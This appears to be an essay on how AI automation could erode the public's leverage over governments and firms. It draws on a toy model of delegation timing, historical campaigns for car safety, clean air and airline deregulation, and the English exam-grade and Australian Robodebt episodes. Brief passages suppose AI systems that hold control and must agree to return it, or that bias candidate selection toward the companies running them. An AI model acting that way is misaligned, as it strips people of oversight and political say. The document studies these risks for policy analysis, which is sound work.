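During a strike, an employer loses whatever the strikers would have produced. If AI can immediately do half their work, the employer loses half as much, and if AI can do all of it, the employer may want them to leave. Refusing to work for a harmful company loses its effect in the same way, because the company can use AI instead.

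Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that relied on AI profits to *rentier states*, which are funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens' earnings. Where people pay little tax, they take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that legislatures must tax AI before governments lose their incentive to do so. It overstates the case by saying that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Those two countries suggest that a government can make its citizens comfortable without giving them much say. Norway has remained a democracy with a large oil income, but it was already a democracy when it found oil. Norwegians also still work and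 pay taxes, so their experience doesn't show what would happen if the state no longer needed their work or taxes.

A tax on AI might add to the problem. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state becomes the main distributor of wealth created by AI, people will depend on the state more than it depends on them. The money would replace lost wages but not the leverage that came with earning them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) looks for an economic arrangement that would give people something like the power workers now have to withhold labor.

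Governments, even totalitarian ones, also need people in their security services to carry out orders. Police officers can refuse to arrest protesters, and soldiers can refuse to shoot them. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the number of people whose refusal could stop a government, and might let it prevent protests altogether.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought who studies the concentration of power, made a similar argument in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. Anyone who wants to run Amazon, invade a country or stage a coup currently needs many other people to cooperate, which limits how outrageous the project can be. Hadshar expects that limit to disappear if AI becomes able to do most or all human work. She said she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving.

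Workers could gain leverage before they lose it. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. If AI did everything in the economy except maintain power stations, the maintenance technicians could shut down nearly the whole economy. But they would be a small group with a lot to gain from bargaining, and they might settle for higher pay without asking for anything for the public.

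### How long resistance stays possible

An invented formula shows how the timing might work. Let *d* be the share of all tasks that people have delegated to AI. Suppose the desire to resist grows in proportion to *d*, because delegation becomes harder to ignore, while leverage equals the share of tasks that people still do. The pressure that the public can put on institutions is then

pressure = *d* × (1 − *d*)

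Suppose institutions give way only when pressure exceeds 0.21. Pressure is that high only when AI does between 30% and 70% of tasks, because too few people object below 30% and those who object above 70% have too little to withhold.

Now suppose that votes supply a fixed 0.3 of the public's leverage however much AI does, and that work supplies the other 0.7. Leverage becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − *d*), which simplifies to 1 − 0.7*d*, so

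pressure = *d* × (1 − 0.7*d*)

This passes the threshold when AI does about 26% of tasks and never falls below it again.

| Share of tasks delegated | Pressure from work alone | Pressure if votes keep a weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.30 |

When AI does everything, votes are people's only remaining leverage, so the pressure they can exert equals the weight of their votes. If that weight is fixed above 0.21, people can resist indefinitely. If it is only 0.1, they can resist only while delegation is between about 28% and 83%.

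Faster delegation also leaves the public less time to act. If votes have no effect and AI takes on another 5% of all tasks each year, the public has eight years. At 20% a year, it has two years, which may be less time than a legislature needs to pass a law.

Slow recognition could prevent effective resistance. Suppose AI takes on another 10% of tasks each year and people react to the situation as it was two years earlier. Pressure from work alone is then (*d* − 0.2) × (1 − *d*), which peaks at 0.16 and never reaches the threshold. If votes have a weight of 0.3, pressure still reaches the threshold, but only after AI has taken over about 54% of tasks, compared with 26% without the delay.

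Real delegation would not follow such a smooth curve. If AI replaced one occupation at a time, the first layoffs could alert other workers while they were still able to strike. If it replaced most occupations at once, the layoffs that made people notice would also take away their power to strike. The formula also assumes that people object more as delegation spreads, but they might get used to it instead.

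In both versions, people can act during the middle of the transition. The versions differ on what happens later, which depends largely on whether voting remains effective once people have little economic leverage.

### Elections without economic leverage

Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less. Politicians might ask AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Citizens would find it harder to understand or criticize the results. A government that no longer needed its voters' work or taxes would also lose less by restricting their rights.

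Qureshi doubted that this would happen in a country like the United States. She said people had spent decades campaigning for the vote and would surely be outraged if anyone rolled it back because of economic change. Hadshar agreed that Americans would keep the vote, but described a scenario in which party insiders choose the candidates with help from AI systems that favor the large technology companies running them. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the best state benefits. Voters go along because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide the country's foreign policy and investments and shape what its people believe.

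For this to happen, competing parties would have to rely on similarly biased systems, and outsiders would have to be unable to win by campaigning against them. Political entrepreneurs would want to court voters with no jobs and plenty of free time. Hadshar also allowed that coordination tools could make majorities more powerful than they have ever been.

But voters would need to care about the subject. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that visible crises will crowd out attention to slow losses. A government facing a sudden rise in unemployment will put its money and staff into emergency relief, and may neglect the expertise it needs to make its own decisions. In Sahoo's simulation, the decline in people's capacity to challenge AI decisions becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 if governments adopt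 safeguards such as registers for contesting decisions. These dates follow from equations Sahoo chose and are not evidence about real institutions. Sahoo also thinks the loss would become visible only once it was irreversible. If so, a calm public would be consistent with the theory whether or not anyone was losing influence, which would make the theory very hard to test until it was too late.

The strongest evidence that votes alone can protect a group's interests may come from retired people. They have no labor to withhold, and many receive more from the state than they pay in taxes, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Voters might protect payments to people displaced by AI in the same way, because a missed payment is easy to notice and blame on the government.

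Retirees, however, live in societies that still depend on human work. They have children with jobs, many own property, and the officials who pay their pensions expect to retire themselves. A country where hardly anyone worked would have none of that support. Voters who defend their pensions are also defending their income. People could successfully punish any government that made them poorer and still lose their say over war, investment or the law. Kulveit and colleagues think economic growth could hide this kind of loss, with people remaining wealthy while their share of economic power shrinks.

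### Did majorities ever have this control?

Some critics deny that the public has much control to lose. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that democracies already fail to hold economic power to account, even when they work normally. On that view, people who hope democracy will restrain AI companies are relying on a power it has never had.

Even a large majority often cannot get what it wants. If most citizens wanted a company to shut down a data center, they could not simply order it to. Courts protect the company's property rights, and legislators have other business. Some of these obstacles exist for good reason, since they also protect unpopular people from the majority. But because of them, anyone who claims AI is taking control away from the public needs to say how much control the public had before.

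If a supermajority of voters care enough to elect legislators who agree with them, those legislators can usually change the law, and a company must then obey or leave the jurisdiction. So the public may have considerable power that it rarely uses, and that power could decline for years without anyone noticing because nobody had tried to use it.

The objection also weakens the case for relying on elections to solve the problem. If votes have always been weak against wealth, their weight in the formula should be well below 0.3, and people must have owed more of their past influence to their work. They would have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, but that influence would be more vulnerable to automation.

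### Handing over decisions without losing control

Another objection is that people lose nothing by handing decisions to a system that decides better than they do. Someone who gets the right answer on a disability claim in a day is better off than someone who waits six months for the wrong one. Human officials can be careless, prejudiced or corrupt. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect that a highly automated state could have less crime, less low-level corruption and better public services. Boudreaux says AI has in many ways increased his own agency, because he can now build apps and simulations he never thought he could make.

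Officials who can refuse an unlawful order can also obstruct a lawful one. Suppose voters elect a government that promises more generous disability benefits, and officials who disapprove keep rejecting claims. Software that followed the new law exactly would give the voters more influence. But a thousand officials also provide a crude protection, because a minister cannot change how they all behave overnight, as he might with software. Whether automating the agency gives the public more or less influence therefore depends partly on who can change the software and whether courts and legislators can see what it does.

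People already let judges, central bankers and airline pilots make decisions for them. They can hand over a decision and keep their influence if they can take the decision back. Boudreaux gives several reasons why taking decisions back from AI might be hard. People may have lost the skills to decide for themselves, and removing AI systems from many connected organizations would be costly and complicated. If AI systems had gained control themselves, they would also have to agree to return it.

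Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and keep the expertise they would need to do it. The benefits agency could, for example, keep fifty officials to decide a random sample of claims without AI. The agency could check the software against their decisions, and the officials could train others if it had to stop using the software. On the earlier assumption about refusals, adding them to the ten managers would also raise the chance of someone resisting an unlawful order from 9.6% to 45%. But the agency would have to pay fifty salaries every year, even in years when the software worked well and no minister gave such an order.

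## Scattered interests that won: car safety, clean air and airline fares

People who notice a loss while they still have leverage must organize to stop it, and Olson's theory predicts that a large public usually won't. Yet between 1966 and 1978 Congress passed three laws that went against powerful American industries. The main beneficiaries were people who rode in cars, breathed polluted air or bought airline tickets, and they had almost no organization of their own.

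### General Motors and Ralph Nader

In 1965, road accidents in the United States killed 49,000 people and disabled 1.8 million, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). Lost wages, property damage, medical bills and insurance overheads came to at least $8.1 billion, or $89 for each of the country's 91 million vehicles. The risk was spread across the whole population but was not small, since about one American in 4,000 died on the roads that year.

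Carmakers had long blamed drivers and roads for crashes. In *A Moment in Time*, a history for the Federal Highway Administration, Weingroff (2021) recounts that Ford advertised a car with extra safety features in 1956. The car sold badly, and the industry concluded that safety did not help sales. The federal government regulated train and plane safety but left cars to the states, more than half of which had no vehicle inspection law.

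Abraham Ribicoff, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, opened hearings on traffic safety in March 1965. Ralph Nader, a lawyer in his early thirties, advised the subcommittee without pay while writing *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which came out that November. Safety campaigners often blamed crashes on the "nut behind the wheel," but Nader argued that drivers would always make mistakes and that engineers already knew how to build cars that protected people when they did.

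General Motors, whose Corvair the book attacked, had hired detectives to find something to discredit Nader. They asked his friends and relatives about his politics and why he wasn't married. The day after Nader testified in February 1966, two men trailed him at the Capitol and made a guard suspicious. Newspapers picked up the story, and in March the company's head, James Roche, apologized to Nader at a televised hearing. The book became a bestseller.

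The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act passed the Senate by 76 votes to 0 and the House by 365 to 0, and President Johnson signed it that September. It required federal safety standards for new cars, banned the sale of cars that did not meet them, and made manufacturers tell owners about defects. Johnson's own proposal had been much weaker.

Nader gave his time, but taxpayers bore much of the cost of organizing because they paid for the subcommittee's staff and its 11 hearings. General Motors also contributed unwillingly in 1970, when it paid $425,000 to settle Nader's lawsuit over its investigation of him. Nader promised to spend what was left after expenses on monitoring the company.

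The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2015), which enforces the standards, estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, with the yearly number rising from 115 to 27,621. These figures include lives saved by features that carmakers installed before the standards required them, or that no standard ever required, so they overstate the effect of the law alone. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, credits the legal changes with saving more than 3.5 million lives, but that figure probably includes the effects of better roads and less drunk driving. NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, a quarter fewer than in 1965, although Americans now drive far more.

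### A president and a senator compete over clean air

Federal law before 1970 contained almost nothing that would count today as meaningful pollution control, according to a law journal history by Daniels and colleagues. City dwellers all breathed the same dirty air, and none of them could have cleaned it alone. Carmakers had a large and immediate stake, because the Clean Air Act of 1970 required them to cut emissions from new cars by 90% by 1975, according to AutoInformed's *Earth Day Milestones*.

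In April 1970 millions of Americans took part in the first Earth Day, a national day of rallies and classes about the environment. Politicians were already competing for these voters. Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator from Maine who chaired the subcommittee on pollution, was a likely opponent for President Richard Nixon in 1972. Salon's *Nixon's environmental bandwagon* (2016) describes how Nixon set out to look greener than Muskie. In January 1970 Nixon promised Congress the most comprehensive and costly pollution program in American history, apparently expecting the high cost to appeal to voters.

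Earth Day's volunteers supplied much of the public pressure, and Muskie's subcommittee wrote the law at public expense. Senators of both parties spent months on it, and it passed with no opposition in the Senate and one vote against it in the House, according to National Geographic. Nixon considered vetoing it because Muskie had added tough requirements for carmakers. Legal Planet's *The Clean Air Act Turns Fifty* (2020) reports that aides persuaded him to sign on December 31 and try to amend the law later.

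Congress later gave the industry some relief by relaxing the limit on nitrogen oxides. But in 1990 another Republican president, George H. W. Bush, signed amendments that strengthened the act. According to National Geographic, the law has reduced air pollution by 70%, even though the country has more people and cars. The Natural Resources Council of Maine, an environmental group, puts the benefits in 2020 at more than 30 times the costs.

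### Cheaper flights

The Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's example of an agency that kept newcomers out of an industry, protected the airlines and had set fares since 1938. Even Portside's *The Surprising Collection of Politicos Who Brought Us Destructive Airline Deregulation*, an article hostile to the reform, says the board guaranteed airline profits and rejected nearly every attempt to lower fares.

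Economists could show passengers what this cost them, because the board did not control flights within a single state. Bailey reports in *Air Transportation Deregulation* that fares were half as high in states with little regulation.

Stephen Breyer, a law professor who worked for Senator Edward Kennedy, pointed out that lower fares would make Kennedy look like a champion of consumers at a time of high inflation. Kennedy held hearings in 1975. At one of them, according to the trade group Airlines for America, a woman asked why he was bothering with airlines when she had never flown. Kennedy told her that this was what he was trying to fix. She stood to gain from the reform but was very unlikely to join a lobby for airline passengers.

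In 1977 the economist Alfred Kahn took over the board and began to loosen its rules. According to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas and Political Entrepreneurs* (2012), his allies included the American Conservative Union, the liberal-leaning citizens' group Common Cause, businesses and consumer organizations. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 let airlines set their own fares and choose their routes, and provided for the board's closure. After inflation, typical fares fell roughly 40% between 1980 and the mid-2000s, though more efficient aircraft would have brought some of that saving without deregulation.

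Universities and taxpayers had paid for most of the work, through academic research, Kennedy's staff and Kahn's salary. Econlib (2009) concludes that academic ideas mattered more than special interests. McDonnell, in *What caused airline deregulation*, questions that account and looks to economic interests for an explanation. Because airlines could not cut fares, they competed by adding flights and meals, which reduced their profits, so some may have had less profit to defend by the 1970s. The Hoover Institution also lists a split among regulation's organized defenders as one of the circumstances behind the reform. The airline case is therefore weaker evidence than the other two that a scattered public can beat a united industry.

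### Who pays to start a group

Nader, Muskie and Kennedy were political entrepreneurs in Wilson's sense, but such entrepreneurs need money for staff and postage long before members pay dues.

Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, found that this money usually comes from outside patrons. Walker's survey of voluntary associations concerned with national policy drew 564 usable responses. Among citizen groups, which are open to people in any job, 89% had outside help to get started, compared with 34% of groups whose members worked mainly in profit-making businesses. The table shows where the help came from for groups founded after 1945.

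| Source of start-up money | Citizen groups | Profit-sector groups |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 68% | 20% |
| Foundations | 39% | 2% |
| Other associations | 23% | 3% |
| Government | 10% | 6% |

Individuals were also the boldest patrons. Government agencies mostly waited until a group had a record before they supported it.

Walker's results count against Olson's by-product theory as an explanation of citizen groups. Only about 15% of these groups offered members insurance, and on average they got about 1% of their revenue from insurance commissions and direct services. The American Association of Retired Persons and its sister organization for teachers did grow as Olson would have predicted, by offering medical insurance and trips. Together they had 13 million members by 1979, but few citizen groups resembled them.

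Patrons fund groups despite the free-rider problem, but most of the people who benefit still give nothing. These groups also tend to work on the concerns of people with money to give. Walker could survey only groups that still existed in 1980, so the results don't show how many failed for lack of a patron. They also don't show how often the surviving groups changed a law.

### Blame that voters can trace

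Legislators who fear blame at the next election may protect people who are not organized at all. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold developed this idea in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). Wikisum's *Arnold*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, explains that legislators consider both voters' current preferences and those voters might form if someone drew their attention to an issue. Voters are more likely to react if an effect is large, comes soon and hits people near them, and if an "instigator" such as Nader complains about it.

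This would explain why nobody in Congress voted against the final vehicle safety bill. Most voters had never asked for it, but after the hearings any member who opposed it risked facing a challenger who could point to a fatal crash in the district.

Arnold's mechanism can work even if officials don't expect scrutiny every time. *Conditions for Political Accountability in a High-Choice Media Environment* compares it to an audit, which can deter misconduct even if it is only occasional.

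Legislators can also use Arnold's reasoning to escape blame. If they want to pass something unpopular, they can make its effect hard to trace to their vote, for instance by putting a pay raise for themselves in a much larger bill.

The evidence for traceability is mixed. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* reports two survey experiments in which political elites considered whether voters could link a policy or a problem to them, but voters were indifferent to it. But Hamel's *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, which compares two federal jobs programs from the 1930s, suggests that traceability does matter to voters. The Works Progress Administration, which hired people directly, increased support for the Democrats who had created it. The Public Works Administration, which paid private companies to do the hiring, had no detectable effect on votes. The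 findings may differ because voters in the 1930s were reacting to jobs they could see, while those in the experiments were judging policies in a questionnaire.

Hamel studied credit for benefits, but blame for harm could work the same way. If a welfare office paid a software company to make its decisions, claimants who lost their payments might be less likely to blame the government.

### Allies that make a cause look legitimate

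Trumbull (2012), in *Strength in Numbers*, rejects the dominant view, which owes much to Olson, that consumers are too scattered to influence policy. According to Trumbull, consumers have to convince legislators that their aims are more legitimate than the industry's. They do this by forming "legitimacy coalitions" with unlikely partners, including regulators and parts of industry, around a story about the public interest, such as protecting people from harm or giving more people access to something. Trumbull uses this argument to explain why industry had less power than most people think over farm policy in Europe and drug policy in the United States.

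Kahn's coalition fits this description. A senator could easily dismiss a consumer group as left-wing or an airline as self-interested, but it was harder to dismiss conservatives and liberals asking for the same thing. Kennedy's answer to the woman who had never flown was about access to air travel.

The 1966 campaign had no comparable coalition. General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors all resisted at first, according to the University of Delaware. The detectives General Motors hired did more for Nader's legitimacy than an ally could have, because the public could compare a lone lawyer with the company that had tried to silence him. Opponents of AI delegation can't plan on similar help.

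### Five questions for each case

The mechanisms suggest what to look for in a new campaign. The table uses the same questions to compare the three laws with a limit on AI delegation.

| | Car safety | Clean air | Airline fares | AI delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could people trace the harm to someone? | Yes, after Nader blamed car design | Yes for smog, rarely for one person's illness | Yes, to the board that set fares | Sometimes for a wrong decision, rarely for lost influence |
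| Who paid to organize? | Nader and taxpayers | Volunteers and taxpayers | Universities and taxpayers | Patrons, existing organizations or politicians would have to |
| Did a large interest side with the public? | No | No clear case | Yes, some businesses | Possibly, where delegation threatens an industry or profession |
| Did people have to give up something they enjoyed? | Very little | Very little | Very little | Often, some speed and savings |
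| Could the harm still be undone? | Yes, for future passengers | Largely, as new cars replaced old ones | Yes | Perhaps not, once people lose skills and leverage |

The campaigns helped make harms traceable to their causes. Anyone could see a wrecked car in 1955, but most people blamed the driver. Nader showed that carmakers could have prevented many of the deaths. Economists did something similar when they compared air fares across states. A researcher might do the same for AI delegation by showing that an agency with an AI system obeyed unlawful orders more readily than one with human officials. But lost influence is harder to see than a car crash, and nobody has yet made such a comparison.

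Congress did much of the organizing in all three cases. This is encouraging for scattered publics, because they already pay for legislators and their staff. But Ribicoff, Muskie and Kennedy acted in a country where politicians needed votes and institutions needed workers and taxpayers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI delegation weakens those needs, it would also give future legislators less incentive to act as these senators did.

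Delay also did less damage than it might with AI delegation, because the public kept its leverage while it waited. The deaths in cars before 1966 were irreversible, but airline passengers still got lower fares after waiting 40 years.

### Keeping the car

The largest difference is in what the laws required of the people they protected. The people killed in unsafe cars were users of the product, just as the people who lose from AI are often its users. But the 1966 law let drivers keep driving. Suppose, with invented figures, that better locks and a padded dashboard added $50 to the price of a $2,500 car. The buyer would pay 2% more for the same car, with a smaller chance of dying in it.

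In 1970 Bill Downs of ABC told viewers that the nation must choose clean air over gasoline-powered transportation if it could not have both. He also said, in *Nixon Signs the Clean Air Act of 1970* (Downs, 1970), that under the law Detroit had to create a technological revolution, "or someone else will." Carmakers changed their engines and exhausts, and drivers never had to make that choice. Airline passengers may have lost some legroom and hot meals, but most wanted cheaper tickets.

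Americans were less willing to accept rules that affected their own behavior. Regulators required that most cars of the 1974 model year not start until the people in the front seats had buckled up. The device would have saved lives, but drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement within about a year. According to the notes on Arnold's book, even a proposed gasoline tax of ten cents a gallon met fierce opposition.

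Many limits on AI delegation would resemble the gasoline tax more than the padded dashboard, because the public would have to give something up. Engineers could remove a dangerous steering column without making the car less useful. But when an insurer replaces its adjusters with software, no human has to read the claim, so customers get paid faster and adjusters lose their say. A law that brought the adjusters back would slow payment, and each customer would regain only a tiny share of whatever influence the law preserved.

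Some rules would inconvenience users less. An agency could publish how its software makes decisions, or let people appeal to a human if the software refuses them, and most claimants would still get their answer in seconds. Campaigners would probably win such rules most easily. But these rules would leave most of the delegation in place, so they might correct individual mistakes while doing little to preserve the public's influence as workers and officials.

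Users may also accept a sacrifice if everyone has to make it. Many of the parents studied by Bursztyn and colleagues wanted a ban on AI for all students, although their own children used it. Most drivers didn't argue that they would pay the gasoline tax if everyone else did. The difference may be that parents feared their children would fall behind other students, while few drivers bought gasoline because their neighbors did. People are therefore more likely to support limits on AI where they feel pushed into using it than where they simply like it.

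### How often scattered interests win

These cases are famous because the public won. For every campaigner like Nader who succeeded, there may have been many whose hearings changed nothing, so three successes are weak evidence of how often scattered interests win.

To avoid choosing issues by their outcome, the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues picked lobbyists at random from disclosure reports filed with the Senate and asked what each had been working on most that week. They interviewed people on every side of the resulting 98 issues and followed the issues for four years. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, they found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy and that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

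One reason is that rich and poor groups often work together. A Cato Institute review highlights the book's finding that interests rarely lobby alone and that businesses and citizen groups are sometimes on the same side. When a wealthy company and a small charity share a victory, the charity's success weakens the statistical link between money and winning, even if the company's money made the victory possible. The result therefore doesn't show that money is useless.

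*Assessing business advantage in Washington lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015) compares businesses with other groups on the same 98 issues. Businesses that faced opposition were less likely than citizen interests to get what they wanted. In a summary for Good Authority, four of the researchers instead described the two as equally successful overall when opposed, with citizen groups ahead under President Clinton and level with business after George W. Bush took office. Either way, the results contradict a strong version of Stigler's theory in which the concentrated interest nearly always wins.

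Businesses did much better when nobody opposed them, as when they secured money for Army helicopters. Citizen groups that faced no opposition got no such advantage, and officials mostly ignored them. Groups that wanted changes to the criminal justice system, for example, had no organized opponents but couldn't get enough support to achieve much. The researchers suggest that businesses can afford to pursue many goals at once, while citizen groups have to save their money for the biggest fights. A government contract for AI software could easily be one that no citizen group has time to oppose.

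The study also provides little evidence about the people Olson was most concerned with. The researchers found their issues by asking registered lobbyists, so a public with no lobbyist could enter the sample only if someone else had taken up its cause. A similar study done before 1965 might have missed car passengers entirely. The 98 issues show that citizen groups can compete once they exist and choose to fight, but not how many shared interests never have a group to fight for them.

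They also show a strong bias toward existing policy. According to a review by Yackee (2010), policy changed on 40% of the issues, and the book treats the ability to block change as an important form of influence. This bias favors companies and agencies wherever the law already lets them delegate to AI.

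## Public revolts against automated decisions: British exam grades and Australian welfare debts

Officials in both England and Australia used calculations to make judgments about people. Existing policy is hard to change, but in August 2020 public anger made England's exam regulator withdraw grades four days after issuing them. In Australia, the government spent more than four years sending unlawful demands to repay welfare benefits to hundreds of thousands of people.

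The English system was a statistical formula, and the Australian one divided a person's yearly income by 26, so neither was AI in today's sense. The cases are useful here because official inquiries documented both the delegation and the response. Britain's statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, reviewed the exam formulas in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) and considered the lessons equally relevant to AI.

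### Grades for exams nobody sat

English students usually take A-level exams at 18, most of them in three subjects. Universities make offers that depend on the grades, which run from A* to E, with U for a fail. In March 2020 the government canceled the exams because of the coronavirus. Ofqual, the regulator, had advised holding them with students spaced apart. Ministers instead directed it to base grades on teachers' assessments, without letting results rise much above the previous year's.

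For each subject, schools estimated the grade each student would most likely have achieved and ranked the students taking it. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the estimated grades would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so accepting every grade would have penalized students with strict teachers.

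Ofqual therefore kept the rankings but, except in small classes, replaced the grades with a prediction based on the school's past results. For each grade, it estimated the share of students who would get that grade or better:

*P* = *c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the share of students who had reached the grade at that school in recent years. The terms in parentheses adjust for how able this year's students were. Ofqual estimated *q* from how students nationally with similar exam results at 16 had done, and calculated *p* the same way for the school's earlier students. If this year's group was stronger, *q* was larger than *p* and the prediction rose. The adjustment was weighted by *r*, the proportion of students Ofqual could match to their earlier results, so it counted for less when many of those results were missing.

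In Ofqual's worked example, a school has 35 students in a subject, and 42.7% of their predecessors got a B or better:

*P* = 42.7% + 0.89 × (43.7% − 38.3%) = 47.5%

That is 16.6 students, which rounds to 17, and the teachers' ranking determined which 17. The top three got an A*, the next five an A and the next nine a B. The student ranked 18th got a C, even if the teachers had submitted a B for them. The student ranked last got a U, because the school's history implied that about one in 35 would fail. Exam boards could still move students near a grade boundary to bring national results into line.

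A school's past results are a poor guide to how a class of three will do, so Ofqual used teachers' grades unchanged where a school averaged fewer than five students in a subject across that year and earlier ones. Where the average was between five and 15, it combined the teachers' grades with the prediction.

### Who lost most

The formula put 39.1% of A-level grades (about 281,000 of 718,276) below the teachers' assessments and 2.2% above them. Most of the lowered grades fell by one grade, but 3.3% of all grades fell by two and 0.2% by three or more.

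Whether poorer students lost most depends on the grade threshold. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) divides students into three groups by how deprived their neighborhoods were. The formula cut the share of grades at C or better by 10.4 percentage points for the poorest group and 8.3 for the richest. It cut the share at A or better by 10.4 points for the poorest group and 11.4 for the richest.

It also depends on the comparison. The table shows how far the richest group was ahead of the poorest.

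| | Grade C or better | Grade A or better |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 exams | 7.7 points | 7.6 points |
| Teachers' grades, 2020 | 4.3 points | 8.4 points |
| Formula, 2020 | 6.4 points | 7.3 points |

The formula narrowed both gaps a little compared with the previous year's exams, but widened the gap at grade C compared with what teachers had just recommended. The Office for Statistics Regulation thinks the belief that the formula disadvantaged poorer students was a key cause of the anger, though the regulators found that gaps between groups had not widened.

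Private schools benefited from the rule on small classes. Their share of grades at A or better rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, while the share at sixth-form and further education colleges, which often teach large groups, rose by 0.3. Ofqual knew about this problem but found no solution. It also knew that a brilliant student at a school with poor past results might get an unexpectedly low grade, and it relied on appeals to correct such cases.

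### Four days in August

Before results day, the plan had wide support. According to Roger Taylor's *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, 89% of respondents to a public consultation agreed with the aims of the statistical approach, and all the teaching unions backed it. Taylor concluded that people can easily believe a policy is fair overall and change their minds very quickly once it affects them.

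Early warnings about the grading system changed little. Schools Week's *Grading system risks 'inaccuracy and bias' against disadvantaged pupils, MPs warn* reported that Parliament's education committee wanted Ofqual to publish its method immediately. Ofqual refused. Halfon (2020), the committee's chair, wrote in a letter, *Cancellation of 2020 exams and 2021 exams series*, that Jon Coles, a former senior official in the education department, told ministers in July that the formula might get hundreds of thousands of results wrong.

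Students got their A-level grades on Thursday, August 13. Some lost university places, and crowds of students protested outside the education department in London. The Royal Statistical Society (2020) formally asked for a review the next day. Members of the governing party also complained. Simon Jupp, the Conservative MP for East Devon, wrote that some local schools had fared better than others but that "individual problems were universal," and pressed ministers for answers.

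On Saturday Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, then took them down at about 11 p.m. because ministers wanted something more generous. Its board met several times that weekend, and on Monday Ofqual announced that students would get the grades their teachers had given them, or keep the formula's grade if it was higher. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also abandoned similar formulas.

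Every student whose grade had fallen benefited from the reversal, including those who had not protested, so it was a public good in Olson's sense. Many students helped to win it anyway. Protesting took an afternoon, they could go with friends, and they had a great deal to lose. Even so, Olson would have expected more of them to free ride.

### How Robodebt turned a yearly income into a debt

Australia pays many benefits every two weeks, and people who earn more in that period receive less. Under the scheme popularly known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services tried to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a government agency's overview of the later inquiry. The department took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported.

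In an invented example, a student earns A$1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then studies for the other 13, earning nothing and claiming benefits. Averaging spreads the year's income of A$19,500 evenly, at A$750 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$750 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$9,750 in total. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the student gets a bill for A$4,875, although every report they made was true.

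Income averaging works only for people with steady earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who advised the inquiry, notes that it was especially unsuitable for students because the tax and academic years do not coincide.

Estimates of robodebt's scale vary depending on what is counted. The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

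### Years of objections

In January and February 2015, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might need a change in the law, according to the legal journal LSJ. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not disclose how the department intended to use averaging, and the inquiry found the proposal misleading.

People who challenged their debts often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that a tribunal ruled against income averaging many times, but the scheme continued. Each ruling settled one person's debt. The inquiry later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish its important first-level welfare decisions where people could easily find them.

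The Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report. The government persisted until November 2019, when it said it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful that month. In 2020 the government reduced the debts to zero and settled a class action in a deal The New Daily puts at A$1.2 billion.

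The Labor Party promised a royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, and set one up after winning the 2022 election. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal," as JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports. It also found evidence that had not been considered in the first settlement. In June 2026 a judge approved another settlement, worth A$548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people, some of whom had waited since the scheme began more than a decade earlier, will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. That September, Parliament passed a bill that would exempt the payments from tax and income tests, according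 to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

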